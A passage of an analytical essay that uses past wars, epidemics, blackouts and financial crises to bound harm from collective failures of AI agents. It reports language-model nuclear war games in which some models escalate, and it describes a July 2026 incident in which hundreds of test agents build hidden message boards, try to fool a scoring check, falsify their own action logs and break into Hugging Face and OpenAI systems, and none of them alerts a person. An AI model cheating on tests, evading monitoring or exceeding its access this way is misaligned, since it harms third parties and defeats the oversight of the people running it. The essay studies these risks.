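Even two centuries of fairly good data don't show whether war has declined. A few years of data on failures among AI agents would be much weaker evidence that their risk was falling.

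### Nuclear weapons and the ceiling

We can learn little from past wars about the worst war possible today, because almost all of them were fought without nuclear weapons. The only nuclear weapons used in war were the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. Earlier armies could kill only the people they reached. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone.

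Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do that. Five billion is more than 60 percent of humanity, over three times the share killed by the worst war on record. Such a war could also escalate within hours, too fast to be described by a pattern found in yearly data.

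Decades without a nuclear war are only modest evidence of safety. If we count ten crises that could have led to one, their peaceful outcomes are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of nuclear war as high as 26 percent per crisis. Fear of these weapons may also have prevented large conventional wars, in which case nuclear weapons made war less frequent but increased the damage that the worst war could do.

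### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents escalate as states do. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the experiment with imaginary nations that Hammond and colleagues described. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), they put five models of the time in charge of eight countries. All five escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's war game, so such results depend partly on how people set the models up.

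Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and announced its own intended move. Both then acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their actions could differ from their announcements. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

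At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. A model's action became all-out nuclear war three times, but only once, with Gemini 3 Flash, was this deliberate. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

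The other two all-out attacks came from accidents. Payne had programmed the game to sometimes make an action more extreme than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash expected GPT-5.2 to keep avoiding nuclear weapons, as it usually had. On what became the last turn, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Neither model chose that outcome, so it is a small example of emergent failure, although Payne had built such accidents into the game.

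GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne suggests that its safety training produced restraint that held only until defeat seemed certain. Someone who tested the model only in open-ended games would have judged it much safer than it was.

Models also differed when they played against copies of themselves. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear escalation by the fourth turn. Sharing a model can apparently make agents either patient or aggressive with each other, though one game per model is little evidence.

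The game was unrealistic in ways that encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding could only bring a model closer to losing. Play could end in victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or at a turn limit, but not in a settlement, so the game could not show whether models would find the kind of bargain that Fearon described.

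Accidents were also frequent. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating further, so a side that took ten such actions had a 40 to 80 percent chance of at least one accident. Some instructions included a warning to the leader that the opportunity might not come again. The models also lacked the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. No people played the same game for comparison, but Payne reports that an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

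Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. To the objection that the Cold War setting determined the results, he replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles. The rates of nuclear use are therefore poor estimates of what would happen in a real crisis. The contrast between games with and without deadlines is more useful, although Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the effect of the story around them.

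### Which agents could fight a war

In a war, the expectation of attack spreads from one side to the other. Each side judges the threat by what it can see of the other's preparations, and the expectation grows when each responds more forcefully. Exhaustion, fear and negotiation can limit it. The same mechanism applies to AI agents if they have opposed goals, the means to harm one another and the authority to use those means without asking permission.

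Military systems are the closest parallel. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and advice on decisions, but that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war. Although an AI adviser has no authority, an officer with two minutes to respond may have little choice but to accept its recommendation. If agents helped start a war between states, it would be fought with the same weapons as a war started without them, so the record of past wars would apply almost directly. The record of banking crises would apply in the same way to a chain of defaults that agents set off.

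Agents that defend computer networks could also fit this precedent if their owners allow them to strike back. One agent might mistake another's scan for an attack and attack in return. In Richardson's equations, a group can be unstable even if every pair in it is stable, and many such agents could form a group like that. They would usually do harm by deleting data and interrupting services, so they would probably do far less damage than a war unless they could reach hospitals, power grids or weapons. A hostile act can also do most of its damage by spreading like an epidemic. The worm NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, began as an attack on Ukraine and then spread around the world.

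Most other agents lack at least one of the three conditions. Coding agents on the same project largely share a goal, and agents that buy and sell for their owners have opposed goals but few ways to harm each other. Trading agents can still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both owners, for the reasons Fearon gave. If a seller's agent would accept 100 and a buyer's agent would pay 120, but both bluff until the talks fail, their owners lose the 20 they could have shared. The agents might avoid this more easily than states do, for instance if a trusted program checked both agents' limits without revealing them, or if a court enforced the contract.

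## A real collective failure of AI agents compared with the five classes

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and looking for a way to cheat. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

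*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI with the records of about 1,300 agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material, and they warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught.

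### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it from July 7 and meant each to work alone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up on them. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

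On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in a storage system that the other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the system as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They could have got full marks by handing the codes in, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they had obtained them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they set up large projects to fool it. One agent became a coordinator, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, because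 the results might help the others.

The attack grew out of these projects. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, that was the main motive for about 60, and about 30 were after solutions or other agents' records. Early on July 11, an agent showed the others that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, and some 700 joined in total. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

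OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making 14,666 edits between May 11 and July 2, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

### The damage and the end of the attack

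The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of its systems. They took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test or a related one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

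*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) estimates that the agents' computing for the attack might have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at consumer prices. This figure does not measure the harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' scores did not improve, so they gained nothing from the attack.

Most of the attackers, including the main coordinators, stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and had gained administrator control of one cluster of machines by July 19. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI connected the two attacks on July 20 and stopped all use of the main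 model on July 25.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier message board on June 27 and decided that the test could continue.

### How far the attack was an epidemic

The incident only partly fits the definition of an emergent collective failure, because a test of a single agent could have revealed the tendency to cheat, though probably not an organized campaign by 700 agents. The mechanism-match questions show where it resembles each of the five classes.

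| | What spreads? | Through what link? | What amplifies it? | What limits it? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2026 attack** | Text, and the plans in it | A shared message board | Reported successes, pooled work | Running time, lockout, shutdown | Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| **Financial crisis** | Losses, fear | Debts, prices | Forced sales, runs | Capital, central banks | Firms, savers, workers |
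| **Grid failure** | Load | Power lines | Overloads, automatic disconnection | Spare capacity, islands | Customers |
| **Epidemic** | A pathogen | Contact | Copying in each host | Immunity, fewer contacts | The hosts |
| **Ecological collapse** | Pressure on a resource | Shared use | Slower renewal | Restraint, reserves | People who depend on it |
| **War** | Expectation of attack | Signs of the other side's plans | Retaliation | Exhaustion, fear, bargaining | Both sides, civilians |

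An epidemic comes closest, because agents learned methods by reading one another's text. One method let an agent falsify parts of the record of its own actions. At least three agents seem to have found a way to do this without being copied. The practice spread after another agent posted a version with reusable code, and about 7 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied eventually used it.

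But the agents didn't need earlier messages to start building message boards again. They had made their first one in May. OpenAI erased it on July 6 while repairing the storage system, and by July 8 agents had built two new ones. The agent that started the larger board didn't know about the other. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on the same internal research model, and OpenAI found that this model had sometimes learned during training to use improvised channels. Erasing every message would therefore not have stopped the behaviour. Shared-model correlation explains why it kept reappearing, and infection explains how particular methods spread.

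The message board also spread messages more the way a contaminated well spreads disease than the way a cough does, since a single message could reach every agent that came to read. The number of agents posting went from 1 to 53 in three hours. After six hours it was 76, whereas multiplying at the same pace would have brought it to about 2,800. Many more joined when OpenAI started new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. The number of agents with tasks they couldn't solve probably limited the spread, because agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. *Mind Viruses* similarly found in its experiments that agents with no task were the easiest to infect.

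Unlike people who catch influenza, these agents usually had a reason to join. In the sample of 100, an AI classifier labeled 97 as showing an interest in the scoring program and 21 as showing a wish to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, a model of the spread would have to include what agents expected to gain, which the standard epidemic equations leave out.

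### Debts, overloads, shared resources and enemies

No agent owed another money, and losses did not spread from one agent to the next. The rush on July 11 somewhat resembled a bank run, because hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. But each person who joins a bank run leaves less for the others, whereas anything one agent learned at Hugging Face was available to all of them. The closest thing to a debt was one agent's agreement to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. The agent then tried to delay the experiment, but apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to honour the commitment.

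An overload did occur, but it interrupted the agents' cooperation rather than driving the attack. On July 4, heavy use by agents knocked out the storage system that held the first message board, and the repair erased the board. In Motter and Lai's networks, the load from a lost hub moved to other nodes and brought them down. When the coordinators, the busiest agents, stopped on July 12, the attack faded instead. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, and the search had found little of use, so nobody can say how much the coordinators mattered.

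Unlike fishers, who deplete a common stock, these agents built one up. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. The jump in participation from 20 to 90 percent looks like a regime shift, although it followed a discovery that made the attack more promising rather than a slow build-up of pressure. It resembles one more closely in how hard it was to reverse. Later agents found the old board and took up some of its customs. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left there to regain administrator control of the storage system.

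The attack was hostile, but it didn't escalate the way a war does. Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke the agents and at first didn't know whose they were. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent thought the error message meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

The agents did conflict with one another. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and after a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 of them adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Most of these conflicts were what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, since the agents had much the same aim. Some of the conflicts slowed the attack.

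### A class for harmful cooperation

The central feature of the attack was that agents worked together against an outsider, and none of the five classes describes this. People do the same in cartels, mobs and organized fraud. Hammond and colleagues list collusion among the ways AI agents can fail, so harmful cooperation could arguably be a sixth reference class.

One argument for adding it is that the usual remedies can backfire. Fishers who talk to one another may avoid overfishing, and depositors who trust one another can leave their money in the bank, but better communication among the attacking agents made them more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

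Cartels and frauds are also limited by their members' disloyalty, a check that the other classes don't show. A cartel often breaks down because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the rest, and many governments offer leniency to the first member that confesses. The agents showed little of this disloyalty. In the records of about 1,300 agents, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did. The record of human conspiracies would therefore understate what such agents could do, because human conspirators sometimes defect.

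A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 may explain the sudden jump in participation. In the model, each person joins once the number of people already rioting reaches that person's threshold. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so a small disturbance in one crowd is weak evidence about how large the next could be. The agents' reasoning that their peers were already taking part fits this model, although nobody has measured their thresholds.

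A single objector can also stop a group. One agent found that it could send emails and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it considered it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

One objection to adding a sixth class is that the existing explanations already cover most of the attack. The shared model explains the agents' common tendency to cheat, infection explains how their methods spread, and the harm was that of an ordinary computer break-in. Adding a class after each surprising event would also produce classes with only one member, which cannot support an estimate.

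The class also has unclear boundaries, and its worst case depends largely on where they are drawn. Cartels take people's money and seldom kill anyone. The organizers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and their followers also cooperated to harm others, and they killed more than half a million people in about a hundred days. Armies cooperate to harm others too, so the class could include most wars. The statistics are also poor, because successful conspiracies stay secret and most of the known ones failed.

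These objections count against using the record of harmful cooperation to set a bound, but not against recognizing the mechanism. Someone who looked only for the other five would have had no reason to measure how readily agents help strangers, or whether any agent would report the others.

### What the attack can show about agents with many owners

The attack shows that hundreds of agents can find one another and organize without a person arranging it. It can't show how often agents with different owners would do so, because nearly everything about the test favoured cooperation. The agents had one owner, and most used the same model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. They had similar tasks, could write in a shared place and ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products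 could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same test. But if there were 100 times as many agents, a rate 100 times lower would still lead to the same number of attempts.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour extends beyond one model. About 5 percent of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, though both models came from the same developer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Those cases suggest that cheating is common, but not that agents from different companies would cooperate.

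Such agents could meet on public websites. Volunteers have found likely traces of agents' messages on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are small, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell who was running the agents. Owners whose agents compete might also give them reasons to withhold information or expose one another. The agents in OpenAI's test did not have such reasons.

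If agents with many owners did cooperate in an attack, the attack would probably be harder to end than this one. OpenAI controlled the computers, the message board and the models, and could switch all of them off. Stopping all use of the main model still took six days from the alert of July 19. If the agents had thousands of owners, no single company could switch everything off, and some owners might not know that their agents were involved.

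## How far the bound moves with the choice of class

The July attack resembled an epidemic more than a blackout. That judgement greatly affects estimates of how bad such failures could get, because the Black Death killed about 17 million times as large a share of humanity as the Iberian blackout of 2025 did.

### The five records side by side

A dash marks a place where no figure is good enough to use.

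| Class | Worst case on record | Deaths, share of people affected | Deaths, share of the world | Tail index | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crises | Chile in the Great Depression, almost half of output per person | – | – | 3.53 (output, wars included) | All output |
| Grid failures | By people, India 2012; by known deaths, Spain 2025 | 0.00035% (Spain) | 0.000002% (Spain) | 1.37 (people cut off) | The connected grid |
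| Epidemics | Black Death | – | 35% | 0.62 (deaths) | Everyone |
| Ecological collapses | Irish potato famine | 12% | 0.08% | – | None short of extinction |
| Wars | Three Kingdoms | – | 19% | 0.53 (battle deaths) | Everyone |

The shares of the world are deaths divided by the world population at the time. The share among people affected depends on where one draws the boundary, which is easy for Ireland, with a little over 8 million people before the famine, but much harder for the Black Death, which devastated some regions and spared others. The toll of the Three Kingdoms wars comes largely from Chinese censuses, which missed people the collapsing state could no longer count, so even the 19 percent is doubtful. The grid row leaves out power cuts caused by storms or extreme cold, because the weather itself also kills people.

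Clauset points out that dividing by the world population treats everyone on Earth as equally likely to add to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion turns the 7.5 million deaths of the second-century Antonine plague into 283 million today. Anyone who rescales past failures among AI agents will have to decide whether to make a similar assumption, because the harm may not grow in proportion to the number of agents.

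The tail indices also measure different things, and changing the unit can change the index even when the events stay the same. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson collects published indices for many kinds of disaster. He reports that hurricanes have an index of 0.98 in dollars and 0.58 in deaths, so the one-in-100 hurricane is about 110 times the threshold in dollars but 2,800 times in deaths. Hanson suggests that large disasters may disrupt a society so badly that deaths rise out of proportion to the original damage, though he notes that the pattern could have other causes.

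### The one-in-100 event in each class

Under a plain power law, one event in 100 exceeds the threshold times 100^(1/*a*). Four of the classes have a fitted tail if we use a broader record of economic disasters in place of one for financial crises.

| Class | Tail index (95% range) | Threshold | 100^(1/*a*) | One-in-100 level | Level at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 0.53 (0.39–0.67) | 7,061 battle deaths | 5,900 | 42 million battle deaths | 6.8 million to 950 million |
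| Epidemics | 0.62 (0.38–1.7) | 200,000 deaths | 1,700 | 1.2 billion deaths | 29 million to virtually everyone |
| Blackouts | 1.37 (1.0–1.7) | 230,000 customers | 29 | 6.6 million customers | 3.3 million to 21 million |
| Economic disasters | 3.53 (2.4–6.1) | 32% fall in output | 3.7 | 82% fall in output | 68% to 90% |

For wars, the calculation is 7,061 × 100^(1/0.53) = 7,061 × 5,937, or about 42 million. For blackouts, it is 230,000 × 28.8, or about 6.6 million. The threshold of 230,000 customers is about where Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's fit to American blackouts begins, and the factor of 28.8 comes from the index Nesti and colleagues used.

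Epidemics need an extra step because Cirillo and Taleb's curve includes a scale, β, of 1.17 million deaths. With ξ for 1/*a*, which they estimate at 1.62, the level is

*u* + (β/ξ)(100^ξ − 1) = 0.2 million + 0.725 million × 1,737 = 1.26 billion.

Reversing their transformation, which includes the ceiling of 7.7 billion people, lowers this figure to 1.16 billion. A plain power law from the same threshold would give only 350 million, so the result depends on the scale as well as the index.

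The economic figures come from *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011), which studied 157 falls in output per person of roughly 10 percent or more in 36 countries. These include falls during the world wars as well as the Great Depression, so the class is wider than financial crises. The paper fits the power law to *z* = 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of output lost, so *z* is 2 when half of output is gone and 10 when 90 percent is gone. A 32 percent fall corresponds to a *z* of 1.47. Multiplying by 3.69 gives 5.42, which converts back to a loss of 82 percent. The one-in-100 disaster in this class would therefore ruin a country, even though an index of 3.53 is mild compared with 0.53.

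The highest level is about 1,600 times the lowest when each is divided by its own threshold. One is a number of soldiers killed and the other is a ratio of outputs, so the comparison shows only how the tails differ in shape.

To compare deaths from epidemics and blackouts, we assume roughly that each customer stands for 2.5 people and that a blackout kills about 11 people per million, the rate estimated for New York in 2003. The one-in-100 blackout then kills about 190 people, and the one-in-100 epidemic kills about 6 million times as many.

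The thresholds affect the result. If the classes included every epidemic and war with at least 1,000 deaths, the one-in-100 levels would fall to about 220 million deaths for epidemics and 13 million battle deaths for wars. The worst events would be the same, but each class would contain more small ones.

### What the error ranges do

The highest multiple of a threshold is about 28,000 times the lowest if every index is at the heavy end of its range, and about 450 times the lowest if every index is at the thin end. The gap in deaths between epidemics and blackouts ranges from about 300,000 to 13 million.

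The ranges for blackouts and epidemics are approximate. The blackout range assumes 59 events and a standard error of *a*/√*n*. The epidemic range comes from varying the index with the scale held fixed, which probably makes the range too wide because the two estimates depend on each other.

The uncertainty can also change how the classes rank by tail heaviness. The epidemic tail could be anywhere from no heavier than the thinnest estimate for blackouts to heavier than the tail for wars. Epidemics still come out far deadlier than blackouts in every case, mainly because the two records start from very different thresholds.

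### Choosing within a class

Someone who has settled on epidemics still has to decide which ones. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives a tail index of 1.05 for outbreaks between 1960 and 2015 with more than 300 deaths. Most of these were local outbreaks, and for some pandemics the data include only one country's deaths. With that index, about 1 in 100 outbreaks in this class kills more than roughly 24,000 people.

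Corral fitted an index of 0.344 to the epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's much older list that killed more than about 33,000 people. Because that curve has no ceiling, it puts the one-in-100 epidemic at 21 billion deaths, nearly three times the world population. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), a fuller analysis of the same list, reports that artificial data from a log-normal tail had statistics indistinguishable from those of the real epidemics. Choosing between the two curves is therefore another judgement that the record cannot settle.

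In a blog post, *Epidemics are 98% Below Average*, Hanson extrapolated a measles power law even further. Applied to ten billion people, it gave an average of 42 million infections a year, most of them from the 0.3 percent of years in which everyone is infected. Someone who looked only at a typical year would miss most of the expected harm.

Internet worms spread according to much the same equations as plagues, but their worst case is far smaller. NotPetya's estimated cost was about 0.01% of world output in 2017, whereas the Black Death killed about a third of humanity. Choosing plagues for their larger death toll would mean accepting a weaker match for how fast failures spread among AI agents.

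In finance, the choice between flash crashes and depressions matters just as much. The 2010 flash crash caused no measurable loss of output, whereas US output per person fell by more than a quarter during the Great Depression. Taking the bound from flash crashes means assuming that buyers will return before anyone goes bankrupt, which is an assumption about what stops a crash rather than about the agents.

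The class of wars depends on which wars are included and what counts as a single event. Clauset and colleagues report that wars between states since 1946 killed about 93,000 people in battle on average, compared with 21,000 for civil wars. Including only great-power wars raises the starting point further. If that class began at 200,000 battle deaths and kept the index of 0.53, one war in 100 would kill at least 1.2 billion soldiers, far more than armies have. The same figure for all wars above 7,061 battle deaths is 42 million.

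Casualties from attacks and battles within a war have a much thinner tail than casualties from whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the density exponent at about 2.5 for events inside a war and 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, which gives tail indices of about 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The one-in-100 event is therefore about 22 times the threshold inside a war and 720 to 10,000 times the threshold for whole wars. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one failure or as some 17,600 separate actions, and a tail fitted to the actions would be a poor guide to the size of the next campaign.

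Even with the same wars, the answer can depend on the type of curve fitted to them. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, forum writer Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to war deaths as a share of the population, and he reports an astronomically low annual chance of extinction. Clauset's power law gives the opposite extreme. It needs a ceiling to rule out impossible death tolls, but the ceiling doesn't show which curve to trust for tolls just below it.

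### Mixing classes by weight

An analyst who can't decide between two classes may give each a weight. Suppose a failure has a 90 percent chance of belonging to a class with a tail index of 2 and a 10 percent chance of belonging to one with an index of 0.5, and both have a threshold of 1. The chance that the harm exceeds *x* is then

0.9*x*^(−2) + 0.1*x*^(−0.5).

For the class with an index of 2 alone, the one-in-1,000 level is about 32. For the mixture, it is about 10,000, more than 300 times as high. At *x* = 10,000, the heavy-tailed class contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the other class contributes less than one in 100 million, so almost all of the risk at that level comes from the heavy-tailed class, which has a tenth of the weight.

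| Weight on the class with index 0.5 | One-in-1,000 level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 35 |
| 1% | 116 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 |

The heaviest tail has little effect on the level when its weight is below the stated probability. When its weight is well above that probability, it almost entirely determines the level, which is then roughly (*w*/*p*)^(1/*a*), where *w* is the weight, *p* the stated probability and *a* the smaller index. At any weight above zero, the heaviest tail dominates at sufficiently extreme levels, and the average harm is infinite unless there is a ceiling.

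Because the uncertainty is about which class the failure belongs to, the correct method is to average the two classes' probabilities of exceeding each level. Averaging the indices or the levels instead gives very different answers. The weighted average of the two indices is 1.85, which would put the one-in-1,000 level at 42, and averaging the two levels gives about 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to real classes. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve, about 63 percent of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill more than a million people. If those epidemics have a weight of 1 percent and blackouts have the other 99 percent, an event drawn from the mixture has about a 0.6 percent chance of killing that many. Practically all of that chance comes from the 1 percent weight on epidemics.

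Even a long, mild record can miss the worst kind of disaster in a mixture. In a blog post, *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, Hanson concluded from Barro and Jin's work that economic downturns lack the long tail of wars and plagues. Their fitted curve supports this, since only about one in 3 million of the disasters that cut output by at least 32 percent would cut it by 99 percent. But Barro and Jin warn that a second kind of disaster, far rarer and with a much heavier tail, could be missing from their data. If it had a 0.01 percent chance of striking a country each year, 5,000 country-years would contain none about 61 percent of the time.

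### An earlier attempt with AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The essay won a second prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Its estimate covers superhuman AI in general, which might be a single system, rather than failures that arise from interactions among many agents, so its method is a more useful precedent here than its numbers.

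Freitas-Groff gathered several estimates within each class and averaged them in two ways. The table gives the results for extinction over 50 years.

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier threatening technologies | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
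| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, was used only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might control. The arrival of a more intelligent species received the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the other classes received far less. The estimated chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined.

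Some classes require strong assumptions because the outcome has never happened. Freitas-Groff counted earlier inventions that people could reasonably have feared would end humanity, and started from a standard prior that assumes little about the extinction rate. After *n* such inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2*n* + 2). Ten inventions give 4.5 percent, whether or not any of them was dangerous.

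The choice of which species to count mattered just as much here. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only suitable comparison, the rate is 50 percent. If all eight great ape species count as intelligent newcomers, and only humans caused such extinctions, the average is 6.25 percent. With 450 primate species, it is 0.11 percent. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", meaning each side of an argument can answer with another class, but maintains that some classes are more plausible than others and that the range is still informative.

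The two averages differ by a factor of more than 100 because a low estimate pulls the geometric mean down much further than the arithmetic mean. Suppose one class gives a 10 percent chance of disaster and another gives 0.001 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, and it would stay near that figure even if the lower estimate were zero. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent, and it falls to zero if either estimate is zero. Freitas-Groff used a version based on odds and replaced the zeros with the next-lowest estimate, which is why the geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the arithmetic one.

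If the classes are rival accounts of how a failure works and exactly one is true, the probability of harm is the arithmetic average of their probabilities, weighted by the chance that each account is right. Forecasters often use geometric averages to combine several people's opinions about the same event, but here a geometric average would nearly remove the contribution of the class that produces almost all of the large disasters. In the mixture with indices of 2 and 0.5, the arithmetic average gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm above 10,000, while the weighted geometric average gives about 1 in 25 million.

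### Weights from mechanism match

The weights could be based on how closely each class matches the mechanism of the failure. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reasoned partly this way in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters into one record, then compared AI with the forces behind them. AI can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems can learn to coordinate, as groups of people do. These similarities are reasons to give some classes more weight, but they don't determine how much more.

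One way to weight the classes is to score each on the five mechanism-match questions. Suppose a class with a tail index of 2 matches a planned system of AI agents on all five, and a second class, with an index of 0.5, matches on only one. If the weights are proportional to the scores, the second class gets one-sixth of the total weight, and the one-in-1,000 level is about 28,000. Another rule divides the weight by ten for each missing match, because a chain of causes may fail when any link is absent. The second class then gets 0.01 percent, and the level is about 32. Two people who agree on every answer could therefore get levels that differ by a factor of nearly 900 because they turn scores into weights differently.

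The importance of each of the five questions also depends on the purpose. What amplifies a failure affects how far it spreads, while what limits it and who suffers affect how much harm it does in each place it reaches. If we give weight to the whole record of epidemics because agents copy texts, we also count deaths from a biology that agents don't share. It would be better to estimate how many agents a text could reach and, separately, what each of them could damage.

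Starting from an acceptable risk and working back to the weights can reduce the need for exact weights. In the example with indices of 2 and 0.5, keeping the chance of harm above 10,000 below one in 1,000 requires confidence that the heavy-tailed class should get a weight of less than 10 percent. For harm above 100, the limit is about 0.9 percent. It is easier to argue about whether a weight is below such a limit than to defend a precise value, and evidence that a particular amplifier is missing, or that a brake works, is directly relevant to that argument.

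## Why AI agents might exceed or fall short of every precedent

The weights in a mixture of past classes add up to 100 percent, so the mixture assigns no probability to a failure that belongs to none of them. If an analyst set aside 1 percent for such a failure, that 1 percent could determine the one-in-1,000 level, and nobody has a record from which to estimate how severe the worst cases would be. Some researchers argue that AI agents could do more harm than any precedent suggests, and others expect much less. They disagree mostly about what would limit the harm. Agents may escape some of the limits on past disasters, but their owners have ways to stop them that nobody had against a plague.

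### Failures that outrun people

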